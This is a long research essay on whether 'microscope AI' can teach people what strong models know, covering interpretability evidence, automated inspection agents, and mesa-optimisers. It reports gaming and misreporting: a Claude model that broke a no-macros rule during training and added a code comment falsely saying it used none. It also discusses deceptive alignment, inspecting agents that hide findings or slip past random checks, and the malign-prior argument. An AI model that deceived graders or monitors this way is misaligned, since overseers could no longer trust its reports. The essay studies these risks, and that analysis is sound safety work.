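*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a curve Olah liked to draw of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. It starts high because the simplest models are easy to read. In a linear model of house prices, for instance, one coefficient is the price of an extra square metre. The curve then dips, Olah theorized, because middling networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger networks form crisper concepts, so the curve rises again until about human-level performance. Beyond that point, Olah guessed, the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

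Olah seems to have used "alien" to mean hard to learn, not impossible. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, he replied that he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions that Go players lack. He expected such abstractions to be extremely useful to anyone who absorbed them, and to take more and more effort to absorb. Studying ordinary image classifiers had taught him a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart.

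Hubinger thought the final decline in interpretability came from assuming an unaided human reader. He suggested that if the reader had help from AI systems, interpretability might keep improving or level off at a high level. That would help with checking a model for danger, but it only partly solves the problem for microscope AI, because those systems would still have to explain the knowledge to a person.

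The evidence for the curve was thin. Olah's main example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected in a later review that a network could use simple concepts that are still hard to recover. For example, people have plenty of ordinary concepts that neuroscientists can't identify from the wiring of a brain.

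In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the rising part of the curve with more than 1,900 online workers. They chose 767 neuron-like units from nine image classifiers. For each unit, a worker saw pictures that activated it strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would give 50%. With real photographs as examples, workers scored about 80% on every classifier. They did no better on the newer classifiers than on InceptionV1, even though some of the newer ones had up to 13 times as many parameters or had trained on 400 times as many pictures. Scores dropped sharply when the two new pictures were less extreme in how strongly they activated the unit.

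This doesn't refute the curve, because AlexNet was not among the nine models and InceptionV1 already came close to human accuracy at sorting such photographs. A defender could therefore place the curve's peak at InceptionV1. Cammarata's retrained networks are a bigger problem for Olah's explanation of the dip, because the small ones had broad concepts rather than confused ones. The far end of the curve matters most for microscope AI, but there is hardly any evidence about it outside board games.

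### Would machines and people find the same concepts?

If the world itself favours certain concepts, even a very strong model might use ones that people have or could easily pick up. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the observation that most details of an object make no difference to things far away from it. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, but an astronomer who wants to predict its pull on Jupiter needs little more than its mass and the position of its centre. If X is the full state of the Earth and Y is the motion of Jupiter, there is a short summary f(X) for which, very nearly,

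P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Once you know the summary, knowing every atom adds nothing. Wentworth claims that human concepts mostly correspond to such summaries, and that many different minds and machines would arrive at roughly the same ones because the summaries work.

One argument that models will share human concepts comes from how children learn words. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort a hundred objects into dogs and non-dogs, and five labelled examples still leave 2⁹⁵ of them. A child who learns "dog" from five examples must therefore have had something close to the category already. This is good evidence that people share categories, but weaker evidence that machines share them too, since machines don't have a human brain or childhood.

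Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023 and found that its theorems did not yet support its main claims and that it had few experiments. The planet model that Vafa and colleagues studied also poses a problem for the hypothesis, because mass is one of the most natural summaries in physics and the model didn't organise orbits by it. The hypothesis might still hold if it is limited to systems that have to predict many different things, but it would then have little bearing on a model trained on only one kind of data.

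Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, it treats pictures and text as projections of one underlying reality, like the shadows in Plato's cave. On this view, models' representations should converge on the structure of that reality as the models improve, even if one is trained only on pictures and another only on words. Huh and colleagues gave three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find a good representation, and training favours simple ones.

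Their main evidence came from showing photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They measured how often the two kinds of model agree about which items are alike:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) contains the k items that model A places closest to item i, and N_B(i) is the same for model B. Better language models agreed more with vision models. But the best overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

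Sharing neighbours is also a weak form of agreement. Suppose one model places "cat", "dog" and "car" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 2.5. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but "car" is nine times as far from "dog" as "cat" is in the first model, and only one and a half times as far in the second. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) compared real similarity scores with scores from shuffled items. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they found that larger models still agreed more about neighbours after correcting for chance, but that the trend in measures of overall geometry largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers pick the best-matching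 layers, so overall convergence remains an open question.

Some of the disagreement is about what "the same representation" means. Suppose two models each turn 100 inputs into lists of 1,000 numbers. If any linear transformation is allowed in the comparison, there will almost always be one that maps the first model's lists exactly onto the second's, no matter how little the models have in common. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that nobody can assess the platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they ignore.

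*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones. Their similarity scores were 0.864 and 0.612 respectively, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of the similarity must therefore come from shared architecture. Training could still account for some of it, since it could break up a meaningless resemblance and build a meaningful one. But the trained models were alike mainly in how they took in a problem, not in how they reached an answer, and they were most alike on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

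*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. This matters for microscope AI because if models grow more alike by approaching the truth, and people are further from it than the models are, the strongest models could share concepts that no person has. The platonic hypothesis alone, unlike Wentworth's, would therefore not reassure someone who wants to read a superhuman model.

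### Concepts without words

A concept can be out of reach for quite different reasons:

- People have no word for it.
- The explanation is too long for anyone to hold in mind.
- No description of the pattern is much shorter than the model itself.

The mildest problem is that people have no word for a concept. Glyph's unexplained scan concept, I87, may be an example. Doctors could give it a proper name, but the name would be useful only if they could also learn to recognise what it stands for and connect it with the rest of what they know.

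In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, the Google DeepMind researcher who co-authored the grandmaster study, propose that people and machines develop new words for the concepts they don't share. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they taught language models one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes answers more varied. Both words convey human concepts to a machine. Microscope AI needs words that convey a machine's concepts to people, which is harder because people can't practise a new word on thousands of examples, as a model can.

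Kim's other remedy is to teach things the learner can't yet do alone but can do with help, which psychologists call the zone of proximal development. Grace Huckins describes Kim's approach in *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, MIT Technology Review's 30 November 2026 excerpt from Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the article says that it is hard to tell how fully the grandmasters understood AlphaZero's ideas, that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists who couldn't explain their methods to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

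Medicine might have something close to such puzzles. A radiologist could guess from an old scan whether the patient went on to develop a disease, then check the records. But the feedback would be much noisier than in chess, since a patient with every warning sign may stay healthy.

### The length of the Riemann proof

In November 2026, mathematicians received an explanation too long to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

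Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. In Sutherland's tests, reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to get through it.

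Understanding the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) describes the 265-page second draft in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

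The outline is much easier to grasp than the details. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent guide, gives it in three steps. The first uses number theory to show that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a bound across long stretches. The second uses analysis to show that a counterexample on one side of a certain line would make the sums exceed that bound. The third uses a known symmetry to rule out counterexamples on the other side. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses tools that number theorists already had, such as theta lifts and Galois representations. The proof is superhuman in length, but its building blocks are familiar, perhaps because Claude, unlike AlphaZero, learned from people.

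Five days after the release, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. It is more than 200 times shorter, and a person reading a line a minute could finish it in about eight months. The length of the first explanation found is evidently a poor guide to how short an explanation can be. An account of a large model with millions of entries might shrink in the same way.

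Networks are harder to understand than Lean proofs, however. Every line of a Lean proof has a precise meaning, and the proof breaks into separate lemmas, while a network's parts have no labels. Claude's proof was also an output, not something people found by inspecting its internals, and they could trust it only because mathematics, unlike medicine, has checkers like Lean.

Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, thinks computers will probably find solutions in the near future that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America. He calls this prospect a "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because to him the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he argues that new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. The shortened Riemann proof gives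 his argument some support, though this approach works only if a solution's structure allows it to be divided.

### Patterns with no short description

Some patterns have no shorter description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ descriptions that are at least 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits. A trained network is far from a random string because it has learned real regularities, but part of what it knows may be impossible to compress. Any explanation shorter than the shortest exact description of what the network does must be wrong about some inputs. No general method can find that shortest description, so researchers who fail to simplify a network can't tell whether they should keep trying.

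The undated post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that models are often hard to understand because their subject matter is complicated. A model that predicts everything people write has to represent anything that exists or could exist, and a different kind of AI system would need representations just as complicated. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues more broadly that complex systems don't reduce easily to simple mechanisms. Both points are fair, but people do understand some complex systems by ignoring most of the detail, as when engineers predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

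The main disagreement is about how much of a network people can safely ignore. In *Take 1* (2022), Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, argues against ambitious versions of microscope AI because a network is always much bigger than anyone's understanding of it, and the extra size is useful. A few strong connections produce much of the result, and many layers of weaker ones refine it. For example, researchers might trace how an image classifier tells cats from dogs and then try to swap the two concepts inside it. Steiner predicts that the swap would be brittle, because information would leak through connections the researchers had left out.

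A commenter called beren replied that perhaps 20% of the circuits produce 80% of the performance, and that important behaviour such as deception would need large-scale coordination that people could detect. Steiner answered that much of a language model's most important thinking may go into reducing the loss by the last 0.01 bits. If so, an explanation could account for nearly all of a model's measured performance and still miss what makes the model better than people. This is a serious worry for microscope AI, because people are most likely to know already the common patterns that reduce the loss most.

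One reply is to let a computer check the whole network, including the parts that nobody understands. For example, if a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. A formal checker can carry such bounds through all the layers and prove, say, that a controller never opens a dam's gates above a certain water level. For large networks, the bounds tend to become too loose to be useful. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher davidad hoped that developers could train AI systems to be checkable, though he now describes that draft as largely outdated.

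Formal checking answers the part of Steiner's objection about safety better than the part about knowledge. Like the Lean certificate, it can establish that something is true without teaching anyone why. It also needs a formal description of the world, which people have to understand to know what the proof guarantees. davidad therefore added a second hypothesis, which he considered speculative: developers could train a purely predictive model of the world that a group of people fully understands, the way scientists understand existing science, and that is still accurate enough for the most important purposes. This approach would keep only the part of the model's knowledge that people can understand.

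That bargain looks better for knowledge of how the world works than for knowledge of what to do. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody can write down how to play like AlphaGo. Microscope AI aims to extract the first kind of knowledge, so it may not need to extract the skills that are hardest to condense. People who had learned the rules from a model would still have to find good moves themselves.

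## Can other AI systems do the inspecting?

Reading a large model by hand would take one person centuries, even on an optimistic estimate. Chris Olah's team got its results by manually inspecting weights and neurons, and Daniel Filan wrote in a review posted under *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* that he didn't expect this to scale. The 2019 proposal left room for automation in acting on the insights, and since 2023 researchers have been automating the inspection as well.

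### Describing features and scoring the descriptions

The usual method goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages marked with a neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
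2. GPT-4 receives only the description and some passages, and guesses the activation on each word.
3. A program compares the guesses s with the real activations a, and the score is their correlation, cov(a, s) / (σₐσₛ).

Suppose a neuron responds only to the Titanic, and its activations on "ferry", "Titanic", "band" and "tugboat" are 0, 10, 0 and 0. A simulator given the description "ships" might guess 10, 10, 0 and 10, which scores 0.33. The description "the Titanic" would score 1.

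OpenAI's announcement reports that scores rose with stronger explainers, and rose again when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples, tested them and revised its descriptions. GPT-4 still did worse than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports that the method also worked less well on larger models, which is a problem for using it to learn from them.

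*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* put the most confident of these descriptions through two harder tests. It tested whether each neuron responded to all the inputs that fitted its description and to no others, and found high error rates. It also tested whether the neuron had any causal role in how the model handled the concept, and found little or none.

For Glyph's medical concepts, Holland and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write each description by comparing 20 patients who had the concept strongly with 20 who had little or none of it. To pass the test that followed, a description had to produce at least 30 right answers when used to sort 40 new patients. Guessing would produce that many only about one time in 500, which means few of the passes are flukes.

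A vague description can still pass, because the comparison patients are chosen at random rather than for their similarity to patients who show the concept. If the concept is cirrhosis, "abnormal liver" might fit all 20 patients who have it and 5 of the 20 who don't. That gives 35 correct answers out of 40, which passes easily. The test can also fail a good concept. Gemini had to interpret the scan concepts from radiologists' written reports, so it could miss findings the reports often left out, such as swollen bowels, which radiologists recognised in the scans themselves.

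### Agents that run experiments

A description of a feature written from a fixed set of examples may miss what the examples have in common. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that tests its descriptions. For each one, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them, and revises the description based on the failures. One feature was first labeled as relating to knowledge and technical troubleshooting, but it actually responded to informal French, and the examples just happened to be about computers. When several unrelated descriptions do equally well, the system reports them all and flags the feature as having no single meaning.

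The headline results are weaker than they look. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was tested on only 60 features. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the harder job of working out what each component does in six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments and used about 14 tool calls per component. It matched the published explanations fairly well, but no better overall than the same model reading a fixed batch of results once.

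The researchers then found that Claude could give one of the answers from memory. When asked about a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name, it listed the components and what each one does without running anything. It had never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms. Memory didn't fully explain its performance, which dropped sharply once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the results it received. The finding is still awkward for microscope AI, because an AI trained on biology textbooks may report that a protein model contains what the textbooks describe, whether or not it does.

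Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, from −1 to 1. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' averaged between 0.02 and 0.21. The experts' scores were not very high either, and some of their labels were doubtful. One head they had described as attending to the previous word attended most strongly to that word only 42% of the time.

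Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe Mechanist, the most ambitious of these systems, as a scientific instrument for studying AI models. One agent proposes hypotheses using a map of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. A second designs and runs experiments with a library of 32 methods. A third checks whether the results hold up under other methods, data or models, and a fourth sends weak work back for revision.

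In one case study, Mechanist searched existing labels of features in the DNA model Evo 2, picked a feature linked to helices (spiral stretches of a protein), and amplified it while the model generated DNA. The predicted helix content of the resulting proteins rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, whereas amplifying a random feature gave 43.2%. So Mechanist can find a feature and show that it affects the model's output, though biologists already knew about helices and other people had labelled the feature.

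Wang and colleagues also tested whether Mechanist could support the claims of 16 interpretability papers without access to the papers. Three human experts gave it between 83% and 92% on the four parts of the work, such as experimental design, and gave lower scores to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Mechanist scored only 67% on safety topics. Each run began with a claim to verify, so the experiment measures how well Mechanist tests ideas more than how well it finds them. AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the human experts noticed subtler errors, and they recommend that people keep setting the goals and criteria.

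### Putting activations into words

Another approach trains a model to read activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned language models on about a million examples to answer questions about the activations of the models they were copied from. Such an oracle tends to answer even when it lacks the information to do so. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes earlier work in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree.

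Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already have, which is a drawback for discovery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with two models. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor R reconstructs h from the text alone. After a warm-up on text summaries, training minimises the average error ‖h − R(V(h))‖². The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

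This has already led to a confirmed finding about a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser repeatedly produced text suggesting that the user's first language was Russian, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language.

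The texts also contain many false statements. One text, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim also tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but too unreliably to settle single cases. All these checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can look up, whereas a microscope depends on statements about what the model knows, which nobody can check that way. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that training scores each text against one activation and does not require it to exclude a rival account.

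In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) came closer to testing for hidden knowledge. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better with verbal descriptions of its own activations than with the essays themselves, so the descriptions brought out information the model had registered but couldn't report. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essays, did far better than Qwen had with either input, so the information was hidden only from the weaker model.

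More training didn't reliably improve the descriptions. On two of their tests, including one for the reasoning behind answers to maths problems, the descriptions got worse even as the reconstructions improved. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

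### Asking the model to explain itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the studied model take part in a conversation with the person trying to understand it. In agentic interpretability, the model works out what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to teach them over many turns. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then choose suitable puzzles. They also imagine researchers questioning a model while disabling parts of it, so that a dishonest model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the interventions reveal.

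Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation is a poor way to get a complete account of a model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they prefer ordinary inspection where the stakes are high. They also note that results are hard to reproduce because the person's replies are part of the method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

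The approach depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that researchers should take advantage of this period. Less than a year later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described a training run in which Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros, then added a line to its code saying it had used none. The verbaliser's texts described this as a trick to mislead the grader.

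### Does the danger come back?

In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the researcher Steven Byrnes attributed the safety of microscope AI to the fact that the model does not consider the consequences of its outputs. In agentic interpretability, the model considers them by design, since a good teacher has to think about the effect of each explanation. Agents that inspect a different model also consider consequences, because they plan, run code and write reports for people to act on. An agent with aims of its own could leave out a finding, or steer researchers towards a harmful one.

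Using an AI agent to read a superhuman model takes less trust than asking the agent for advice, because the model's network doesn't change and anyone can rerun it. People can test a claim that some feature drives a forecast in a way that they can't test a recommendation about the economy. If reading took as much trust as advice, there would be little point in it, since anyone who trusted the agent's reading could simply ask it for advice. But these tests can miss what the agent leaves out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and such an oracle could pass every check on what it did report.

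The riskiest arrangement is for people to read only an agent's summary. It saves the most work, but the agent then decides what matters. Random checks on the claims behind the summary help somewhat. If a fraction f of the claims is false, n checks find at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the claims are false, 300 random checks will find at least one false claim 95% of the time, however many claims there are. But a deceptive agent would need only one false claim, and if that claim is one of a million, 300 random checks will catch it about 0.03% of the time.

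People could instead accept only explanations that a simple program can test, such as a formula that replaces part of the network or a prediction about an intervention. The inspecting AI's motives would then matter much less. But people would lose any knowledge that can't be put in a testable form, which may include most of what a grandmaster would want from AlphaZero. The inspecting AI may also learn to pass the test without becoming more informative, as Bazzani and Mossing's hedging verbaliser did. Passing the test shows only that an explanation fits the model, and the model may be wrong about the world.

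Older, weaker models that people have good reason to think harmless would be even safer as readers, but they would provide less insight. GPT-4 wrote better descriptions than smaller models did, and a weak reader is more likely to give an unfamiliar concept the nearest familiar name.

Narrow tools look like the best bargain at present. A tool that describes one feature at a time, with no say over what to study next, has little room to pursue a plan, and Haklay and colleagues' comparison suggests that researchers would lose little by doing without the agent. That could change as agents improve. A narrow job also doesn't guarantee a harmless model. The oracles and verbalisers begin as copies of the model they read, so they may start out with its faults. (A protein model has no language to start from, so this recipe wouldn't work on it as it stands.)

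Carefully screening a reader's training data may not remove such faults. In another of Mechanist's case studies, a student model learned from an unsafe teacher model's answers about laboratory work, after a filter had removed every answer it classified as unsafe. Both models had started from the same base model. The student still gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. The danger a copied reader poses to microscope AI therefore depends on whether the inspected model has anything dangerous to pass on.

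## Could a model trained only to predict develop goals of its own?

Microscope AI is safe only if training a model to predict produces a model that does nothing else. Training doesn't guarantee this, because gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss, and a good way to predict the world might involve planning, or even goals.

### Why the plan rules out every mesa-optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective it represents explicitly. Something can reliably achieve a result without being an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer who searched for a way to do that.

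An optimiser can produce another optimiser with different aims. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but the brains it produced pursue other things, and some people choose not to have children. Something similar could happen in training. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would earn the same rewards either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully find its way to the furniture instead of the doors.

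In a 2020 overview of safety proposals, Hubinger evaluates each one for outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether developers would like a model that really pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is about whether training produces such a model rather than one that pursues something else. Many of the other proposals try to give the model the right goal, but for microscope AI Hubinger wants the model to have no goal, since a pure predictor doesn't need one.

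If inspectors ruled out every mesa-optimiser, they would never have to judge whether a model's goal was a good one, which could be very difficult. A model with the wrong goal might do well in training because doing well serves that goal, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Such a model might also become harder to interpret. But this approach works only if inspectors can tell optimisation from ordinary prediction.

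### The malign prior argument

Hubinger thought microscope AI probably fails the test of outer alignment, even though a perfect predictor sounds like exactly what its developers want. He based this on an argument about an idealised predictor by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument in detail.

The idealised predictor considers every possible computer program. Before it sees any data, it gives a string of symbols x the weight

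M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and the length is in bits. These starting weights are the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. As data arrive, the predictor drops the programs that got them wrong and predicts with the rest. Shorter programs count for far more, since a program that is 10 bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight. Running time doesn't matter at all.

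Christiano's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take only a few bytes. The post guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings care about what happens in other universes, including ours. They realise that their own physics is simple, so a program that simulates them carries weight with anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior.
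3. They work out where in their universe a short program would probably read its output, and take control of that place. They simulate worlds like ours, and write there the data that a predictor in our world would see.
4. The program that simulates them therefore predicts our data correctly and keeps its weight.
5. When somebody here relies on the predictor for an important decision, the beings change the output to get the decision they prefer.

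The beings succeed only if their program outweighs the honest ones. An honest program has to specify our universe and the exact place in it where the data come from, which may take many bits. The beings can concentrate on the cases that matter to them. The post's guess is that they would care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on those cases would multiply their weight there by 10⁹ to 10¹², equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

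A program that predicts well and then cheats needs no extra instructions for cheating. It contains only the physics and a rule for reading the output, and the beings themselves decide to cheat. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts well. It is less clear why beings with different preferences wouldn't cancel out one another's influence, or why they would think this influence worth the enormous resources needed to simulate other worlds.

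*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. According to the post, for the argument to hold, the beings' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have vast computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes. The former sceptic guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

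Real training also differs greatly from the ideal. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, and Hubinger notes that approximations with a reasonable running time could be completely fine. A neural network does far too little computation per prediction to simulate a universe. Gradient descent adjusts one network step by step instead of weighing every program.

But limiting the computation doesn't remove the whole problem. A commenter on the post suggested considering only programs below a certain length and running time. Over all the data, the resulting predictor's errors are guaranteed to exceed those of any program within the limits by at most about that program's length in bits. Another commenter replied that the predictor might still settle on a smaller learning algorithm with goals of its own, which could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction. If the guarantee allows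 1,000 bits of error, the predictor could be almost perfect for years and then, on one crucial question, assign the correct answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The story about other universes is therefore a poor forecast of what a real network will do, but it does show that a model can predict accurately and still be harmful. Using the model as a microscope would also give such beings fewer ways to influence people, because nobody acts directly on its predictions. They would have to mislead people through what inspectors find inside the model.

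### Predicting a chess player

Hubinger also doubted that one can sensibly separate modelling from optimising. If a world model can answer the question "what is the best action for agent A?", it probably has to run some kind of search to do so.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a chess puzzle in which White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. Black has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A model that has learned only that players rarely give away knights will give this move a low probability. To predict that a strong player will choose it, a model must either recognise the pattern from similar positions, which fails when the position is new enough, or work out that checkmate follows.

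Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, measured how much planning helps. They started with networks that had learned to predict people's moves from games on the website Lichess, and added a search that approximately maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ, π).

Here Q(a) is the expected result after move a, π(a) is the probability that the combined system gives to that move, and τ contains the original network's probabilities. The constant λ determines how closely the system sticks to human habits. These are the shares of moves that each version predicted correctly, using the best setting for the search:

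| Players' rating | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |

Search helped most with the strongest players, who probably plan more. Relying on it too heavily made the predictions worse, because people don't always find the best move. The gains are small, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) found an even smaller one with a more accurate network, where search raised accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%. Still, the predictor with search is the more accurate one, and it has an explicit objective, winning at chess, even though its purpose is only to predict people.

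Jacob and colleagues built that search by hand, but something like it can also develop in training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela Chess Zero's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to predict which moves a full tree search will favour. It therefore predicts a planner's choices, but it isn't a pure case of a model trained only to predict, because it learns from games that networks like it helped to play.

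Jenner and colleagues studied this network without the tree search and found that it still looks ahead, at least in difficult puzzles. A simple probe could read the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. Replacing the activations on the square where that later move would land also changed the network's choice of first move. The average effect was large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%, while the same change to the most important of the unrelated squares would cut it only to about 37%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

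These experiments show that the network represents future moves and uses them, but not that it compares plans against an explicit objective, so it isn't clear that it is an optimiser. Its look-ahead also doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer but output a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but later layers were biased towards safer play. When the researchers counteracted that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who finds planning inside a model therefore still has to check how it affects the output.

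If inspectors halted training whenever they found any search, they might never finish a good model of human behaviour. People write about chess games, negotiations and military campaigns, and predicting that text well means modelling people who plan. If inspectors instead allowed searches that only model other people's planning, they would have to work out whose objective each search serves. That would bring back the kind of judgement Hubinger's plan was supposed to avoid. Developers could reduce the problem by training on data without people in it, such as protein sequences. Hubinger suggests, in discussing a related proposal, that a model is less likely to become an agent if it doesn't model humans. But a model trained this way couldn't teach anyone much about economics or politics.

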